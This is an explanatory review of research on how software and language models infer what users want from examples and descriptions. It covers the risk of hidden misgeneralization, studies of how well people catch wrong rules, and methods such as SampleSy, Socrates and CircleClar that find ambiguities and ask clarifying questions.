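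The email test is especially relevant to hidden misgeneralization because the researchers designed its cases to cover unusual characters, lengths and formats. Only the interviews in which GPT-4 invented cases for participants to judge did significantly better on this test than having no information. Concrete cases may therefore be most useful when a model chooses them to expose exceptions. But the email test had the smallest of the three groups of participants, and that group included people from computer science programs.

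### Misunderstood answers and newer models

An interview can introduce its own ambiguities. GPT-4 asked one person, "Should an email address contain at least one period (.) after the @ symbol?" The person said no, but later accepted "user@domain.edu". "No" could mean that an address doesn't need a period there, or that it must not have one. Li and colleagues describe the answer as noise, but the person may have meant the former, which is consistent with accepting the address.

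A newer model can make worse use of the same interview. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, it wrongly predicted that this person would reject the address, while the original GPT-4 had predicted correctly. GPT-4o still predicted people's taste in articles significantly better from open-ended interviews than from the other methods, but the interviews lost their advantage on email addresses. The researchers found that GPT-4o was more easily misled than GPT-4 by answers like this person's.

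A model's questions can also be too narrow. Mixtral, one of the best openly available models in February 2024, performed about as well as GPT-4 on the articles task. But when one person mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the person finally asked to talk about running instead, it asked whether they had read about how running could help in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

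*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) notes that language models struggle with crucial parts of learning a preference. One response is to calculate which question would be most informative instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang et al., 2025) does this by simulating a person's possible answers, and other systems look for cases where candidate programs give different results.

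Models from 2026 are much better at using the preferences they are given, but they can still be poor at finding out preferences by asking questions. In the shopping benchmark by Saracay and her co-authors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far worse when it had to learn a shopper's preferences in conversation than when it received them at the start.

### Descriptions written by the user and the model

Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023), in *BYOC*, combined an interview with examples in a system that helps people sort emails into important and unimportant ones. The user first describes each category, perhaps saying that work emails are important and promotions are not. The system then goes through ten of the user's emails. For each one, it asks three questions and predicts the category, and the user corrects the prediction and the reasoning behind it. After each email, the model rewrites the category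 descriptions to include what it has learned.

Suppose a user labels an email about a medical appointment as important. That label fits both "medical emails are important" and "appointments are important". The system can ask whether only medical appointments count, and the user can reply that all appointments do. The resulting description also covers a meeting with a university adviser, although none of the examples mentioned one.

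Thirty people built a sorter this way and labelled ten test emails each, 300 in total. The researchers then gave GPT-4 different parts of the information to see which ones helped:

| What GPT-4 received | Test emails sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 200 | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarized | 213 | 71.0% |
| The above, plus labelled emails | 224 | 74.7% |
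| The above, plus the user's explanations | 224 | 74.7% |
| The above, plus the questions and answers | 230 | 76.7% |
| Only the descriptions written with the model | 270 | 90.0% |

About 64% of the emails in the study were unimportant, so people's own descriptions did little better than calling everything unimportant. Adding labelled emails to the summarized version produced 11 more correct answers, and adding the questions and answers produced another six. Replacing all this material with the rewritten descriptions produced by far the largest improvement, 40 more correct answers. Bohra and colleagues attribute this improvement to the model keeping the important points from each email and leaving out irrelevant detail. Participants also said the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

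The 90% figure warrants caution. Participants labelled the test emails after building the sorter, so the questions may have influenced what they considered important. This would favor the descriptions from the same process. The researchers worked with the company that sells the system and recruited participants through direct connections. Thirteen of the 30 participants worked or studied in technical fields, and the study tested only one personal task. The researchers acknowledge that ten emails will probably miss rare cases, which the description will then leave out unless the user mentions them.

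A stronger model can write worse descriptions. In a separate test of identifying the subjects of academic papers, GPT-3.5's descriptions led to 74.8% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for GPT-4's, which were longer and too closely tied to the examples it had seen. Current models can read far more emails at once than those of 2023, so replacing the examples with a short description may matter less now.

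### Are words and examples better together?

In principle, adding examples to an instruction can only narrow down what the person might mean. If V(E) is the set of interpretations that fit the examples and V(W) is the set that fits the words, the ones that fit both are

V(E) ∩ V(W)

The rules that fit both an instruction and a set of examples can't outnumber the rules that fit either one alone. The instruction "remove threats" excludes the rule "remove anything containing 'you'", which might fit the person's examples. An example of what to keep, "They should shoot this in color", excludes the rule "remove any mention of shooting", which GPT-4 might otherwise have taken from the word "threats".

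There can also be no rule that fits both the instructions and the examples, as when the person asked for ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted ".edu". The system then has to choose which to follow, and it may not tell the user. Extra information also doesn't always help real models. Si and colleagues found that instructions slightly worsened the results of one version of GPT-3.

The email study is the most direct evidence that combining a description with examples helps, but labelled emails improved on the summarized version by less than four percentage points, and the study did not test examples without a description. In the comment-filter study, people could add examples to their prompts, but the study did not compare prompts with and without them. *Promptimizer* used both words and labels in each version of its filters, so its experiment tested whether people should guide the changes. A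 proper test of the claim would give the same model words alone, examples alone and both together, and none of these experiments did that.

The benefit also depends on which examples people add. Most of Wang and colleagues' participants who put comments in their prompts were trying to correct mistakes they had already seen. Those comments may settle a disagreement about the word "threat" that has already come up, but they won't show whether the person would want to remove a veiled threat against a senator that nobody has posted yet.

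## Can people notice a wrong interpretation by checking results or inspecting the rule?

Once a system has adopted a rule, the user can check it by looking at some of the results or, if the system displays the rule, by reading it. Looking at results is easier, but a quick look will usually miss a rare error. Suppose a spreadsheet rule gets a fraction *q* of the rows wrong, and the user checks *n* rows picked at random. The chance that every row they check is correct is about

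(1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of the rows are wrong, a user who checks ten has an 82% chance of seeing no error. They need to check about 149 rows to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| Rows the rule gets wrong | Chance that ten random rows are all correct | Rows to check for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 0.25% (one name in 400) | 98% | 1,197 |

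For small error rates, the last column is roughly three divided by the error rate. Finding no errors in ten rows is weak evidence that a rule is good, because a rule that gets a quarter of its rows wrong would pass that check about 6% of the time.

These figures hold only if the user recognizes every error they look at. "L. van" is easy to spot, but 03/04 in place of 04/03 is not. If the user notices only half of the errors they see, they need to check 299 rows instead of 149.

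### Tests that resemble the examples

People rarely check at random. Suppose a rule fails on names with more than two words, which make up 2% of a company's customers. The user tests it by typing in names that come to mind, and only 0.4% of those are long. Ten tests then have a 96% chance of revealing nothing, compared with 82% if the names were drawn at random from the customer list, and the user needs 748 tests for a 95% chance of seeing an error. If only two-word names come to mind, no number of tests will be enough. This can easily happen, because someone who didn't think of long names when choosing examples probably won't think of them when testing either. In the phone-training study by Hong and colleagues, 30 of the 100 participants didn't vary their test photographs at all.

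People may also find a test more satisfying when it reveals little. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) studied people learning to predict what a robot would do. In pilot testing, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. In the main experiment, examples of common misconceptions did not significantly improve participants' ratings of their own understanding.

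### Ten minutes of looking for errors

In *You are the only possible oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) ask how to test a program when the only person who can judge its results knows nothing about software testing. In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues measured how well such people find a program's mistakes. Their 48 participants had taken at most an introductory computer science course. A program had sorted 200 messages into four topics, such as cars and religion, and got 30 wrong. Participants had ten minutes to find the mistakes.

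Without help, they found 6.5 of the 30 errors on average. When the program highlighted the messages it was least certain how to sort, they found 12.2. It also helped to highlight messages unlike those the program had learned from (10.3 errors found) or messages with few of the words most useful for sorting (10.0).

Highlighting uncertain cases doesn't help people find errors that the program makes confidently. One message asked about Mission Aviation Fellowship and belonged under religion, but the program was confident that it was about computers. Only 9 of 24 people found this error when the program highlighted uncertain messages, compared with 19 of 23 when it highlighted messages with few useful words. A rule that fits all the user's examples can easily make confident errors, because nothing in those examples counts against it.

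The program also applied each participant's judgements to similar messages, so about 55 judgements covered 117 messages. When it marked a message as correctly sorted, it was right 92% of the time, and the researchers conclude that people could safely skip those messages. But the program had sorted 85% of all messages correctly to begin with, so the error rate was only somewhat lower among the marked messages (about 8%) than among all messages (15%).

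### FlashProg

In 2015, Mayer and colleagues tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they can read the program or answer questions about it. They built FlashProg, which extracts tables from messy documents. The user highlights a few pieces of text as examples, and the software highlights whatever else its program would extract. The 29 participants worked on three files: a list of bank addresses, the text of an Amazon search for chairs, and a log of five laboratory experiments. They used a different interface for each file:

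- The basic interface showed only the highlighted text and the resulting table.
- The second also described the program in English. Participants could click on part of the description to see alternatives that fitted their examples.
- The third also asked questions about disputed cases. When two programs gave different results, it asked which piece of text to highlight, if any. In a list of authors, for example, it might ask whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards".

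The researchers rotated the interfaces across the files and never told participants about their errors. To count errors, they chose 6 to 13 values in each file that needed particular attention. Counting every wrong value would have given some mistakes too much weight, since overlooking one experiment in the log made more than 140 values wrong.

| | Programs in English | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors than with the basic interface | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
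| Participants who used the feature | 13 of 29 (45%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Confidence in the extracted table | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.07) |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect. Mayer and colleagues call both reductions in errors significant, but a p-value of 0.06 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They found no significant difference in errors between the two new interfaces, and neither took participants noticeably longer than the basic one.

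It isn't clear why the English descriptions would have reduced errors, since more than half the participants never opened them. Nine of the 13 who opened them didn't report using the alternatives. The researchers suggest that participants spent more time looking at the screen when it showed a program, although the completion times don't clearly support this. They also think participants expected finding the faulty part of a program to take longer than adding another example. The questions required less initiative, because the software found the disputed case and the participant only had to choose an answer.

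Participants who were less confident in their results tended to have made more errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, p = 0.07). Feeling unsure is therefore some reason to check the results again, but users can't rely much on feeling confident. Neither new interface significantly changed how much participants would trust the program on other files.

All but one of the participants had programmed before. Among those who finished, people with more programming experience didn't make significantly fewer errors, but one non-programmer is too few to show how non-experts would do. More than 50 other people started the study but dropped out, perhaps because they found it difficult. The error results include the tasks these people completed, but the ratings don't include their opinions.

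Participants also had a sample of the correct table to compare with their own, and every error the researchers counted was in the file on the screen. The study therefore shows that questions help people catch on-screen errors they might otherwise overlook. It didn't test the finished programs on new files, where a hidden misgeneralization would appear.

### Reading the rule

Reading the rule can expose a hidden misgeneralization before it produces a wrong result, which checking the existing rows cannot do. Someone who reads "initial, then the second word" may think of Ludwig van Beethoven, whose second word is "van", even if every name on the sheet has two words. But the person has to read the rule, understand it and think of a case where it fails.

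Early systems made it difficult for people to notice a wrong interpretation. In *Why PBD Systems Fail* (2008), Tessa Lau of IBM reviewed three systems she had helped develop for *programming by demonstration*, in which the user performs a task and the software learns to repeat it. None had become widely used, and Lau argues that poor usability was a critical barrier.

One of the systems, SMARTedit, displayed instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold", but its users wanted summaries like "delete all hyperlinks". Sheepdog, which automated the configuration of Windows computers, displayed no readable procedure, so users could see what it would do only by running it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy isn't good enough if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

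CoScripter automated tasks on websites using plain-text scripts that people could read and edit. But a script could go wrong halfway through and still report success, and few users watched closely enough to notice. Lau also counts supervision as part of the effort automation requires. If someone has to check 149 rows to trust a rule for a 200-row sheet, they might as well do the work by hand. She draws on user studies and informal feedback but gives no figures for how often each problem occurred.

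FlashProg's English descriptions were a direct response to Lau's complaint about obscure instructions, but a rule written in plain words can still be hard to judge. In one of Mayer and colleagues' examples, the correct program for extracting a list of authors ends each list at the "first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase". CamelCase usually means words run together with capital letters, but here it also covers an ordinary name such as "Wang". The researchers admit that even a programmer would struggle to come up with this logic. A non-expert who read it might well reject the program even though it works.

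Le and colleagues reported in 2017 that reading the program did not give users enough confidence in it, even when they knew how to program. They explain that some programs were hard to read, and an expert in Microsoft software said of one, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Users were also unsure what they wanted in unusual cases that might come up later, and clearer wording wouldn't settle that. The researchers based this on their experience, not an experiment, and three of them had also worked on FlashProg.

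### Marking parts of a program

People who can read a program may know which part is wrong without being able to think of an example that excludes it. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a programmer who wants to find the most frequent pair of letters in a text. In the first example, that pair also comes last, so the software suggests a program that takes the last two letters. To correct it with another example, the programmer has to invent a text in which the most frequent pair comes earlier. Marking "take the last two letters" as wrong is simpler, and the software then excludes every program containing that step. The programmer can also mark a step to keep.

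The researchers tested this with 32 software developers, each working on up to three tasks. One group could give only examples, another could only mark parts of the program, and a third could do both. The ranges below cover the medians for the three tasks.

| What participants could give | Time per round | Number of rounds | Completed tasks with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 71–168 seconds | 2–4 | 28 of 32 |
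| Marks on the program | 50–61 seconds | 8–15 | 18 of 24 |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 7.5–8 | 24 of 29 |

Marking parts made each round faster but required more rounds, and the total time did not differ significantly. Participants who could only mark parts also accepted a wrong program more often, although the numbers are small. Peleg and colleagues think this is because these participants saw the program run on only the original example. Participants who gave further examples could see what each step did to several inputs.

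Even people who can read code may therefore judge a rule better when they also see its results. Most non-experts could not use this method, because it involves marking steps in program code, and all 32 participants were developers. FlashProg's clickable descriptions are the closest equivalent for non-experts, but few participants in its study used them to change a program.

### Explanations written by a language model

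Language models can now describe programs in much more natural English than FlashProg could. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such descriptions are enough for non-programmers to spot mistakes. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development with no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person read a language model's analyses of a television company's sales, with the methods explained in plain language and the code hidden. The researchers warned participants that the model often made mistakes, offered a bonus for finding the most mistakes, and asked them to restate each method in their own words.

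Participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. For instance, most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays. This is worrying because hidden misgeneralization often involves a condition that the rule leaves out.

Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 other people. They divided each explanation into clear steps, and for some tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. In one task, the model was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants had noticed this. With clear steps, eight of nine did, but when the explanation also listed alternatives, only four of nine did. Across the eight tasks, participants found more flaws on four and fewer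 on three when alternatives were listed. Many of the alternatives were too technical for participants to judge, so listing them isn't much use unless people can see how the results would differ.

Studies of people building their own spreadsheets and software also find little checking, although people might be better at judging a rule for their own task than the earlier participants, who were checking answers to the researchers' questions. In *TableTalk* (2025), participants who built spreadsheets with a language model did very little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who do *vibe coding*, describing software in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. Non-coders, novices and professionals were all aware of the limitations, but their ability to evaluate and correct the code depended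 on experience.

In *FlowCheck* (2026), three coding systems, including one running Claude Opus 4.7, built four small applications and then changed them in stages. The study found 23 failures, with at least one in every application and from every system. We still don't know how often users would notice such errors. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) identifies this as its main unanswered question, even for users who can read the database queries a model writes.

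Non-programmers did better when they could watch the rule in action. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 of them teach soccer tactics to a system in mixed reality, where a headset adds virtual players to the scene. A participant might act out luring a defender away and explain that they would pass if the defender followed and shoot if not. The system turned this into a program, drew its decisions as a flow diagram, and played out the tactic while explaining each move. Participants could correct the program by talking and demonstrating. Their corrections brought the programs significantly closer to what they intended, and participants found the system easy to use.

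### Agreeing with a rule and predicting what it does

People can agree with a description of themselves that leaves out something important. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a system used three participants' behavior to infer profiles of how they liked it to draw out their wishes. All three generally agreed with their profiles, but when they explained their preferences, they mentioned some that their behavior had not revealed. They also wanted to use one profile as the starting point for every task, so an omission could affect tasks they hadn't yet tried.

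Asking people to predict what a rule will do is a stricter test. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) consider an assistant that remembers a user buying a desk for a temporary workspace. The user chooses a rule for when the assistant may use this memory, and the software shows one use the rule allows and one it blocks to confirm the choice. It might show that the assistant can suggest a matching shelf but can't conclude that the user generally likes pale wood. Both outcomes fit a rule limited to the workspace, but also one that lets the purchase influence recommendations for a new home.

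For the rule limited to the workspace, the software could show 39 such pairs. In 36 of them, every available rule would block the use shown as blocked, so that example doesn't help the user tell which rule they have chosen. No single pair is enough to identify the rule.

In a pilot, 20 people chose a rule and saw one of these uninformative pairs. They then predicted whether the assistant would use the memory to recommend a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten were wrong or unsure about at least one recommendation, although they had just chosen the rule themselves. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The participants were friends and classmates of the researchers, and half of them finished within 41 seconds, so some may have rushed. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a more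 informative pair would have helped.

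## How can a system find the ambiguity and ask about it before it is used?

Software that keeps several interpretations can search for a *distinguishing input*, one for which two interpretations give different results. For the list of 400 two-word names, it could make up a longer name, such as "Ludwig van Beethoven", and ask the user to choose between "L. van", "L. Beethoven" and "L. van Beethoven" before any such name is added to the list.

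The procedure is a loop:

1. Collect the interpretations that fit the user's examples.
2. Find an input on which at least two of them differ.
3. Ask the user for the right result.
4. Discard every interpretation that gives another result.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the remaining interpretations agree on every possible input.

FlashProg asked about disputed text in roughly this way. The loop comes up with the unusual cases, which is the part of teaching that people find hardest, and people only have to judge them.

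### Choosing the question

Some distinguishing inputs reveal much more than others. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with nine small programs that take two numbers, x and y, and return x, y or 0.

| Program | Result for x = −1, y = 1 | Result for x = 0, y = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | −1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 5 |
| x if x is at least 0, otherwise y | 1 | 0 |
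| x if x is at most 0, otherwise y | −1 | 0 |
| x if y is at least 0, otherwise y | −1 | 0 |
| x if y is at most 0, otherwise y | 1 | 5 |
| The smaller of x and y | −1 | 0 |
| The larger of x and y | 1 | 5 |

If the software asks about −1 and 1, any answer eliminates at least five of the nine programs. If it asks about 0 and 5, the answer "0" eliminates only three. Someone who wants the smaller number could then answer questions about 0 and 6, 0 and 7, and so on forever, and the same six programs would remain.

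Ji and colleagues' method, SampleSy, looks for the question whose least helpful answer still eliminates the most. Let V(q, a) be the set of programs that remain if the user answers question q with a, and let w be the total prior probability of a set. The best question is the one that minimizes

max over a of w(V(q, a))

For an expense cut-off between $0 and $1,000, this means halving the range, so the software would first ask about a claim of $500. But the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Even with the nine programs above, there are 9 × 2⁹⁶ combinations of program, question and answer if x and y are 32-bit integers.

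SampleSy therefore draws a small random sample of the remaining programs, weighted by prior probability. It then uses a solver, software that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions, to find the input that best divides the sample. It keeps sampling while the user thinks about the previous question, and takes at most about two seconds to pick the next one. In Ji and colleagues' tests on 166 problems, picking distinguishing inputs at random took 38.5% more questions than SampleSy for program repair and 13.9% more for text editing.

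A later method, LearnSy (Ji et al., SPLASH 2023), considers how much a question is likely to reveal on average, which it estimates with a probabilistic model of which programs behave alike. Suppose 100 equally likely programs remain. One question would divide them into groups of 50 and 50, and another into groups of 60, 20 and 20. Under SampleSy's criterion, the first question is better because its worst answer leaves 50 programs rather than 60. But the second leaves only 44 programs on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 20), so a method that considers averages would choose it.

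### Agreement on a fixed set of inputs

The loop can end too early if the software looks for disagreements between rules only on inputs it already has. It would find none on the 400 two-word names, so it would pick one of the three remaining rules without asking, even though they differ on longer names.

SampleSy's stopping test covers every input the system could ask about, which is feasible when the inputs are numbers or short pieces of text. This is harder with tables and photographs. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choose, Don't Label* that no efficient and reliable method yet exists for generating an image that meets a given set of logical conditions.

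Researchers tested SampleSy, LearnSy and SmartLabel, a similar method for images, by giving each a fixed set of inputs to ask about. The sets averaged 75 inputs for tasks with tables and 375 for tasks with JSON, a format for nested records. They were the largest sets for which every method could pick a question within ten seconds. Each method stopped when the remaining programs agreed on every input in the set, and then returned one of those programs at random. Most failures occurred because the returned program matched the intended one on every input in the set but not on others.

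### Asking about a situation that doesn't exist yet

Barnaby and colleagues' system, Socrates, describes a situation in words and asks a multiple-choice question about it, so it doesn't need an actual table or photograph. For example, it might ask what should happen if a table has several rows for the same user, with the options of one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record.

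Their main example is a user called Alice, who wants to blur every face except her own in her photo collection. She edits one photo to show what she means. Her example fits many programs, including one that blurs everybody who isn't smiling. Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but is not the leftmost person
- Person X, who is smiling and leftmost but not blonde
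- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost

It then asks which faces should stay unblurred. Four of the programs that fit her example lead to four different answers.

| Program | Faces it leaves unblurred | Answer on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Blur every face except Alice's | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur every face that isn't smiling | Alice and X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur every face without blonde hair | Alice and Y | Alice and Person Y |
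| Blur every face except the leftmost | X | None of the above |

The researchers measure how good a question is by its *disambiguation power*, the share of interpretations that it is certain to eliminate:

disambiguation power = 1 − (most interpretations that any answer leaves) / (interpretations before the question)

Each answer here leaves one program out of four, so the power is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. No question with four answers can do better, and a yes-or-no question can't exceed 0.5.

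The figure of 0.75 applies only to these four programs. A fifth program that blurs every face that isn't both blonde and smiling would also leave only Alice unblurred. The answer "Only Alice" would then leave two of the five programs, and the power would fall to 0.6. Socrates would have to ask another question, perhaps about a photo in which Alice is frowning. In the image-editing tasks, Socrates started with almost 1,100 candidate programs on average.

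To construct a question, Socrates first works out the conditions under which each pair of programs would give different results. It combines some of these conditions into a single situation that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for each condition it adds, because long descriptions are hard to follow. It then sorts the programs by what they would do in that situation, merges them into at most four groups of similar size, and finds the shortest description that sets each group apart. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites the question in ordinary English. To save time, Socrates uses only a random sample of the candidate programs in each round, as SampleSy does.

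Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks, starting each with two examples. The table shows how often each method found a program that behaved as intended on all inputs.

| Tasks | Socrates | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| 95 with tables or JSON | 100% | SampleSy 77.5%, LearnSy 76.2% |
| 62 with images | 100% | SmartLabel 85.5% |

Socrates asked between 4.0 and 5.6 questions per task on average, depending on the type of task. The other methods asked a similar number except on JSON tasks, where Socrates averaged 5.6, SampleSy 2.6, and LearnSy 3.4. But SampleSy and LearnSy solved fewer than 65% of the JSON tasks, so they should have asked more questions.

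The perfect score depends on the researchers making sure that the intended program was always among the candidates, and on a simulated user answering every question correctly. They prove that under these conditions the procedure always ends with a program equivalent to the intended one. The earlier methods had the same advantages and still failed on 14–24% of tasks, which is strong evidence against relying on a fixed set of inputs. The experiment doesn't show how often a real person would get the right program.

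### How often people answer correctly

Barnaby and colleagues also had 18 people answer both kinds of question. With the earlier methods, participants had to work out the correct result for a particular input and enter it, for example by typing a table or selecting objects in a photo, whereas with Socrates they chose from a list.

| Type of task | Multiple-choice answers correct | Labelled cases correct |
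|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

Many of the mistakes with labelled cases were slips. One participant had to count the messages sent to each address and wrote 2 instead of 3. Others overlooked a partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photo. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this counting and searching, and people answered them in 48 seconds on average, compared with 56 for labelled cases.

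However, a single mistake can eliminate the program the user wants. If a task takes four questions and each answer has an independent 88.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct is

0.885⁴ ≈ 61%

For labelled cases, the chance that all four answers are correct is 0.641⁴, or about 17%. On JSON tasks, even five multiple-choice answers would all be correct only 29% of the time. Both chances would be somewhat higher if a few people or tasks accounted for most of the mistakes. Still, the gap between 61% and the 100% that Socrates achieved with a simulated user is a better guide to what people can expect than either accuracy figure alone.

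A wrong multiple-choice answer is also harder for the software to detect than a wrong typed one. If someone types a result that no candidate program could produce, the mismatch reveals that something is wrong. But every option in a Socrates question matches at least one candidate, so a mistaken choice never causes a contradiction. The software keeps the wrong group of programs, and all its later questions distinguish only between programs in that group.

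The participants were computer science students with programming experience, and they worked from a written description of each task. Non-experts might find the questions about tables and JSON harder. One question is what should happen to a two-row table whose first column contains −1 and 0. The answer distinguishes a program that removes rows with negative numbers from one that removes rows with zeros, but someone who has never thought about either may not see the point of the question. Alice, however, would know whose face she wants to keep without checking a description.

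### Warning signs in the examples

The methods described so far start from a list of candidate programs. When a language model takes a few examples in its prompt and answers, there is no such list to search. But software can still check the examples themselves for patterns that often have more than one explanation. Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, trained a small neural network to recognize five such patterns when someone extracts pieces of text:

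| Pattern | Typical case | What the examples leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | "123" and "535" at the end of two codes | The last three characters, or everything after the last underscore |
| Same position | "Kumar" from "Mohan Kumar" and "Williams" from "Merve Williams" | Everything from the seventh character, or everything after the space |
| Same text | "11" from two dates in November | Always print 11, or copy the month |
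| Same kind of character | "123" and "53" from between two hyphens | Only digits, or whatever is between the hyphens |
| Repeated text | "1" from "K 1 TFR 1" | The first 1 or the second |

The network was almost 100% accurate on 6,667 test sets of examples. The researchers generated these the same way as the training data, so the result shows that the patterns are easy to learn, but it doesn't show whether they cover most of the ambiguities in real spreadsheets.

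They also describe six cases in which two Microsoft programming-by-example tools, PROSE and Excel, had to process a new input after receiving three examples. PROSE got all six wrong and Excel got four wrong. In one case, the user wanted to put "Mr." before each first name, but the people in the examples had the surnames Mrinesh, Mritha and Mrendash. Both programs turned "Ramesh Bansal" into "Ba. Ramesh" because they had learned to copy the first two letters of the surname. In another, the user wanted the month and year from each date, but the examples were 7 July, 2 February and 10 October, in which the day and month numbers match. Both programs copied the day instead of the month. In every case, a fourth example without the coincidence corrected the software.

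Kumar and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem and didn't test whether users could act on the warnings. A user who is told that all the examples have the same length must still work out whether this matters and think of an example with a different length. The warning does identify what to vary, which people in earlier experiments often failed to do for themselves. But all five patterns concern the form of the text, so the manager with the expense claims would get no warning that every amount happened to be in dollars.

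### Several answers instead of a question

A language model can also write out the interpretations it has found, with an answer for each. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) give the example of a user asking a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Their model outputs a one-sentence description of each interpretation with the matching database query below it, so the user can choose one without a further exchange.

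The researchers trained a small language model to do this by rewarding it differently for ambiguous and clear requests. On an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model's list covers, so a list with two of three valid answers gets 2/3. On a clear request, the reward is the share of the list that is correct, so a list with one right answer and three unnecessary alternatives gets 1/4. Without the second rule, the model could do well by treating every request as ambiguous. The training data needed several valid answers to each ambiguous request but no written interpretations. Models trained this way covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did, and human judges found the stated interpretations meaningful.

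The written interpretations are especially useful when the results are the same. If every horror film in the database had a budget of $20 million, both queries would return the same list, and the results would give the user no reason to prefer either. The sentence "Budget applies only to thrillers" would still show how a saved query would treat horror films added later.

Saparina and Lapata limit the list to five interpretations and suggest that questions may work better when there are more. The ambiguous requests in their main datasets had just over two valid answers on average. Five examples of a personal preference can easily leave dozens of interpretations open, and few users would read a list that long.

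### Ambiguity that the model doesn't know about

A model can list only the interpretations it knows. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, illustrate this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the number of valid answers to a question its *world ambiguity*, and the number of those answers that a particular model can give the *model ambiguity*. A model that knows only the 2016 film has a model ambiguity of one, although the question's world ambiguity is two.

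Their method, CircleClar, estimates which of the valid answers a model knows:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers to the question.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that this is the only correct answer, for instance by adding "in the 1967 film".
3. Put each rewritten question to the model several times, without showing it the earlier answer.
4. Keep the answer if the model returns to it often enough.

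If no answers survive, the model should output "I don't know." If one survives, it should give that answer, and if two or more survive, it should ask the user what they meant.

The researchers tested four models on three sets of questions. CircleClar had the best F-score in seven of the 12 combinations and helped smaller models most. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model, it recovered exactly the right set of answers for 35.0% of 1,000 ambiguous questions, compared with 7.4% when the researchers simply asked for a list once. With the much stronger GPT-5.5, the figures were 19.9% and 16.8%. Errors and gaps in the dataset's answers account for some of the failures, but even GPT-5.5 with CircleClar usually didn't produce the exact set.

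This research used factual questions, not examples of what a user wants, but the distinction matters just as much for examples. A model asks nothing either when the request is clear or when it has not generated the alternative interpretation, and the user sees the same confident answer in both cases. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations the model never proposes are missed. For example, a model that has learned "revert" only as "undo" will not ask an Indian English speaker whether they meant "reply".

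Models don't always ask about an ambiguity, even when they can recognize it. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Su and Cardie, which found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked whether it is, but otherwise just answer it.

A system may be able to combine a language model's knowledge with a systematic search for differences. Barnaby and colleagues let a language-model agent write the initial list of candidate programs, and Socrates then compared them. The model only has to propose the rules, because the search finds situations where they differ. However, the model's list must still include the rule the user wants. If the model writes that rule in an average of one in 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts will all miss it.

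### When a question is worth asking

Socrates keeps asking questions until all the remaining programs are equivalent, so it may ask about inputs that will never occur. For example, if a column contains people's ages, the user has little reason to spend 48 seconds on a question about negative numbers.

Whether to ask depends on how many mistakes the answer would probably prevent. Suppose two rules for shortening names remain. There is a 10% chance that the user wants the less likely one, and the rules differ on one name in 400. On a list of 400 name badges, using the more likely rule would produce 0.1 wrong badges on average, and correcting a badge takes a minute or two. Asking would take more time than it saved. If the same rules determined where to send 40,000 payments, they would differ on 100, and the more likely rule would misdirect ten on average, so asking would clearly be worthwhile.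 Disambiguation power doesn't capture this difference because it measures how many programs an answer eliminates, not how much harm those programs could do.

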